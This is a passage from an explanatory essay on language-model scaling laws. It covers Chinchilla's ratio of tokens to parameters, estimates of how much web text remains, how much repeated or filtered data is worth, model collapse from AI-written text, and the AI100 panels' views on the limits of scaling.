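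Kaplan and colleagues had partly corrected for batch size, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the remaining gap to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they can be half of the parameters in a model with about 20 million. When Pearce and Song counted parameters the same way in small models simulated with the Chinchilla formula, they obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

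The Chinchilla paper contained errors too. Its directly fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, although its other two methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained at about that ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and repeated the fit. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed. The corrected formula also gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts differed from a standard calculation by up to 15.2%, but the ratio stayed near 20 with either set.

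Suppose a developer can use 10^24 operations for training and chooses 20 tokens per parameter. Then 6 × N × 20N = 10^24, so N is about 91 billion parameters and D is about 1.8 trillion tokens. The 2020 estimate of data use gives roughly 0.4 trillion tokens for the same budget, and so a model with more than 400 billion parameters.

Moderate departures from the best ratio waste little computing power, because the loss curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting parabolas, the method Meta used to plan Llama 3, can give biased estimates. On Meta's data, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%, but that error would waste only 6.5% of the computing budget, or about $1.4 million.

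### Smaller models trained on more data

A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but it does not account for the computation needed to use the model afterwards. Every token a model reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter. A company with millions of users may therefore prefer a smaller model, even if training it to the same quality takes more computation.

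Under the corrected formula, a model with 46 billion parameters can match the loss of the 91-billion-parameter model above if it trains on about 4.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.8 trillion. Training then takes 31% more computation, but each token processed in use takes half as much. After about 3.4 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model has required less computation overall. Halving the size again would require about 39 trillion training tokens, and a model below about 14 billion parameters could not match the loss with any amount of data.

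Reflection trained Beam, its 2026 mixture-of-experts model, on 47 tokens per parameter, or about 1,000 per active parameter (those the model uses for any one token). The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so neither ratio is exactly comparable, but running costs depend mainly on the number of active parameters.

Czech and colleagues report that developers still often train the largest model in a family close to the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and deliberately overtrain only the small and medium ones. Training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which works out at about 39 tokens per parameter.

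### From loss to useful abilities

A lower loss does not guarantee the correct answers and working programs that users want. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results to test whether task performance follows a linear trend as the loss falls. Performance fitted such a trend closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

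Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from training compute rather than from the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) covers 66 tasks and notes that performance improves steadily with scale on some but levels off or gets worse on others. It trains a neural network on the records of earlier models instead of choosing one formula for all the tasks. The network's forecasts of accuracy were off by 1.99% on average, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

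In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss had similar abilities even when their designs differed, provided they had trained on the same mixture of text. Loss is therefore a reasonable way to compare designs trained on the same data, but not models trained on different data.

### The return of the single pass

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model reads its data only once. This also simplified the measurements, because the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text as long as every token is new.

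In 2019, language model developers still often made many passes over a fixed collection of text. That year, Aran Komatsuzaki proposed in *One Epoch Is All You Need* to use the same computation for a single pass over a larger collection, since more web text was easy to collect. Bottou and Bousquet had reasoned in the same way about simpler models.

GPT-3 came close to this a year later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, lists how many times training went through each part of the data. Training covered less than half of the largest collection of web text, but went through Wikipedia about three times. Hoffmann and colleagues give similar figures for Chinchilla.

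| Source of text | Passes during Chinchilla's training |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.40 |
| MassiveWeb, a collection of web pages | 1.24 |
| C4, another collection of web pages | 0.77 |
| Books | 0.75 |
| News | 0.21 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 0.13 |

The 2016 panel's distinction between reading data once and reading only a fraction of it applied to different parts of a single training run. The developers had more news and code than they wanted in the mixture, so they used only a sample. They repeated Wikipedia, which was small, to give it more weight.

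### Foundation models

A model that predicts text well has to pick up grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning, which are useful for many tasks. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data at scale that can be adapted to many tasks. GPT-3 is an example. Developers can adapt such a model by training it further on a small dataset, as Sun's team did with images, or sometimes just by writing instructions.

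The cost of pretraining encourages many developers to build on the same few models. Bommasani and colleagues worried that everything built on a foundation model inherits its defects. For instance, if a model has learned a prejudice from web text, it may appear in a hiring tool, a tutoring program and a search engine made by separate developers. An improvement to the shared model can likewise help all three.

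The second AI100 panel reported in the same year. Its chapter *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* attributes most of the visible progress to machine learning "powered by large-scale data and computing resources". The 2016 report had listed scale as one of eleven research areas, and the new panel treated it as a cause of progress in language, vision and other areas. But the panel warned that language models lacked deep understanding of the text they processed, and that good data was hard to obtain for languages with few speakers.

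As an example of scale, the panel wrote that GPT-3 could process over a trillion words. The model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues measured 1.4 tokens per word for web text, and at that ratio the training data came to a little over 200 billion words. The panel may have been counting the raw web pages, most of which OpenAI had filtered out before training.

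## The limited supply of training data, 2022 to 2026

The Chinchilla law, under which training data should grow as fast as parameters, made the supply of text a practical concern. Microsoft and Nvidia had trained their 530-billion-parameter model on 270 billion tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) points out that the new rule called for about 11 trillion, or more than 30 terabytes of text. Most languages have several orders of magnitude less text than that.

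### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text people have put on the public web and when language models would use all of it. They first expected high-quality English text to run out by 2024. In a 2024 revision, they gave a later date, probably in part because new experiments had shown that well-filtered web pages could replace books and other curated text.

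The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index:

tokens on the indexed web = web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

The central values are 250 billion web pages, 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, which give about 440 trillion tokens. All three numbers are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A simulation that varies all three within their ranges gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

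Villalobos and colleagues then make two adjustments. Based on filtering experiments, they think developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse. They also multiply the supply by 3 to 5 because developers can train on the same text several times. With values from the middle of these ranges, 20% and 3.9, the usable stock comes to about 400 trillion tokens.

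The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach the whole stock of 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues combine this trend with a projection based on future computing budgets, and estimate that the text will run out between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028. Training a model on the whole stock at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, some 1,300 times as many as the largest Llama 3 model took. If developers train smaller models on more data to reduce running costs, the text runs out about a year earlier.

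When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the supply would delay the shortage of training data by less than ten months. Including private messages and closed social media would raise the total to around 3,000 trillion tokens but delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and using them would gravely violate people's privacy. Paying people to write would not solve the problem either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

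The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, repeats the range of 2026 to 2032 and offers no new estimate. It also reports that leading researchers believe the supply of high-quality text has already run out. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their training datasets. Reflection did disclose that it trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens in 2026, only about 6% of the 400 trillion.

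The two views may be compatible. The estimate of 400 trillion tokens is based on a developer collecting the entire indexed web and training on the good part of it about four times. Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages behind most open datasets, holds only about 130 trillion tokens. If 20% of that is usable, one pass provides 26 trillion tokens, roughly what Beam's developers used in total. A company that relies on such an archive could therefore run short of new text years before 2028.

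The web is also becoming a poorer source of human writing. AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025, according to research by the company Graphite that Stanford HAI cites.

### Repeating the same text

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. Muennighoff and colleagues tested how well this works by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of the web collection C4. In one group of experiments, they kept the model size and the total number of training tokens fixed, but used less unique text and repeated it to reach the same total. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

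They summarised the results in a formula that assumes each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The constant R*, fitted to 182 of the training runs, is about 15.4. The result is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss, and it replaces the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula. For four passes, R is 3, and the expression in square brackets is 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−0.195)), or about 3.7.

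| Passes over the data | Equivalent passes over fresh text | Value of one more pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 0.002 |

Repetition can therefore never be worth more than about 16 times the original text. Even this is optimistic for very long training, because in the formula the loss can level off but never rise. Models that went through the data 44 times began to get worse partway through training, and Muennighoff and colleagues excluded many such runs when they fitted the constant.

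They used a similar formula for models that are large relative to their data. Its constant is only 5.3, so extra parameters lose value sooner than extra passes over the data. A developer with little text should therefore increase the number of passes somewhat faster than the size of the model. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommends reached a lower loss with the same training compute.

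These results apply when the whole dataset is repeated evenly. Repeating a small part of it many times can harm the model. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made the model significantly worse.

### More computation for the same text

Web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, therefore asked how good a model could become if text were limited but computation were unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, for which about 10 million parameters would be optimal under the Chinchilla law.

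With standard settings, the models soon began to memorise the training text. Too many passes raised the loss on new text, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The first remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step, so that a parameter stays large only if the training data keep pushing it up. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, and 8 to 16 passes over the data, every increase in size lowered the loss:

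loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. According to this formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

The second remedy was to train several models separately, each with a different random starting point and order of the data, and average their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a loss below 3.43. The predicted loss for an unlimited number of models is 3.34, or 3.27 if each trains for more passes with less weight decay. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, Kim and colleagues suggest that a single model tends to learn only some of the many clues to the next word in a text, and that separately trained models learn different ones.

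Combining larger models with larger groups of models would get as much out of 200 million tokens as the standard method gets out of 5.17 times as many, or about a billion. Running many models for every token takes a lot of computation, but Kim and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

The standard method in this comparison already included repetition, so the gain is in addition to what Muennighoff's team found. If it held for the largest datasets, it would postpone the shortage by almost two years at the growth rate of 2.4 times a year. That is a big assumption, because the factor of 5.17 is extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models, and Beam's training data was more than 100,000 times as large as the dataset in these experiments. Kim and colleagues predict, however, from tests with more text, that the advantage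 will persist. Repeating large datasets also has some theoretical support. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) cites an analysis of linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, in which larger datasets could be repeated more.

### Choosing which text to use

Developers do not train on everything they collect. They remove duplicates, filter out low-quality pages, and sometimes prune the rest to keep only the most useful examples. The sublinear methods of 2016 also used only part of the data, but they mostly chose it at random to avoid processing the whole dataset. Modern filters usually process the whole dataset with a program that needs little computation, so that the model, which needs much more, can train on the best part.

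Muennighoff and colleagues tested two such steps by training models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each and comparing them on 19 language tasks. They first took 178 billion tokens of web text and kept the quarter that a language model trained on Wikipedia could predict best. This left 44 billion tokens, and a model trained on them almost twice over did better than one trained on unfiltered text. In the second test, they removed every document that shared a passage of 100 characters with another. This left only 21 billion tokens, and a model trained on them four times over did no better on the tasks. Removing duplicates may still have other benefits, such as making a model less likely to reproduce its training text word for word.

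They also tried adding computer code. Replacing up to half of the text with Python programs did not lower the average score on the language tasks, and scores on two tasks clearly improved. They estimated that doubling a dataset with code and then training on it four times would work about as well as having eight times as much fresh text.

Selecting training data seems to help moderately. Villalobos and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Marion and colleagues, in which the best results came from discarding half of a web dataset that had already been filtered to a fifth of its original size. Tripling the amount of data would have helped more. In another study they cite, careful selection helped about as much as adding 20% more data.

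Stanford HAI is more enthusiastic. Its main example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about one-ninetieth as many parameters as xAI's Grok 4. The AI Index calls their results on several tests comparable and attributes this to pruning, deduplication and curation alone. However, its chart for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, gives 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4. The models also differ in many ways besides their data, so the comparison can't show how much data selection contributed.

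### Text written by AI

In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But when developers train each new model on the output of the previous one, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic over several generations, a problem researchers call model collapse.

Suppose, for example, that an expression occurs in one of every 100,000 sentences, and a model writes 100,000 sentences as training data for its successor. Even if the model uses the expression as often as people do, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in that data. In that case, the successor doesn't learn the expression and cannot pass it on. Over many generations of models, more and more rare expressions and facts disappear.

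According to Stanford HAI's summary of the research, model collapse occurred when AI-generated text replaced real data, and later work found that keeping the real data prevents it. Each generation of models can then relearn rare expressions from the human text. Synthetic text is still not as good as new human text. Mixing the two can make pretraining five to ten times faster, but the final model is no better than one trained on real data. Models trained entirely on synthetic text have done well only when they were small or had narrow tasks.

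### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

AI-generated data has been most useful where a computer can check it, for example by running code or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Developers use such checks in reinforcement learning, usually after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This requires a supply of problems and a reliable way to check answers, but no human text to imitate. Villalobos and colleagues cited AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, as an early success, but doubted whether the approach would work as well for ordinary language, where correctness is harder to check.

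Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation for each piece of information the model learns from. In pretraining, every token provides a correct answer to learn from, but in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model may generate 10,000 tokens in one attempt and receive only a single score at the end.

Developers can also use more computation after training by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as a 100-token reply. Developers can also have the model attempt a problem several times. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, and a program can recognise a correct solution, the chance of at least one success is 65% with ten independent attempts and 99.5% with fifty. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes,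 so the improvement is usually smaller.

Kim and colleagues measured how such gains diminish in the groups of models they trained, although these involve no reasoning. Running K models takes K times as much compute, and the gap between the loss and its limit of 3.34 shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K. The second model therefore closes about half of the original gap, but going from four models to eight closes only another eighth of it.

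### The 2026 AI100 report

A twelve-member panel chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge wrote the third AI100 report. The panel credits scaling with the main recent advances in generative AI, but it also found limits on data and computing power. In Smith's summary, these limits are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute", or computation at the time of use. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and considers the computation for the most advanced models too expensive. It expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

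The panel does not predict a slowdown. It calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and writes that, if this continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The panel has reason to be careful about forecasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), which announces a talk by Wooldridge, lists among the topics why experts had underestimated how far scaling would go.

Models can improve rapidly despite a shortage of text because other things have been improving too. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 6.3. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to the AI Index. A new model's higher scores may come from better training methods, more computation, better-chosen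 data or more reinforcement learning. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one at a time and keep the rest fixed, as Muennighoff's team did with repeated text. Only the developers of the most advanced models could do this for those models, and they no longer publish even the size of their datasets.
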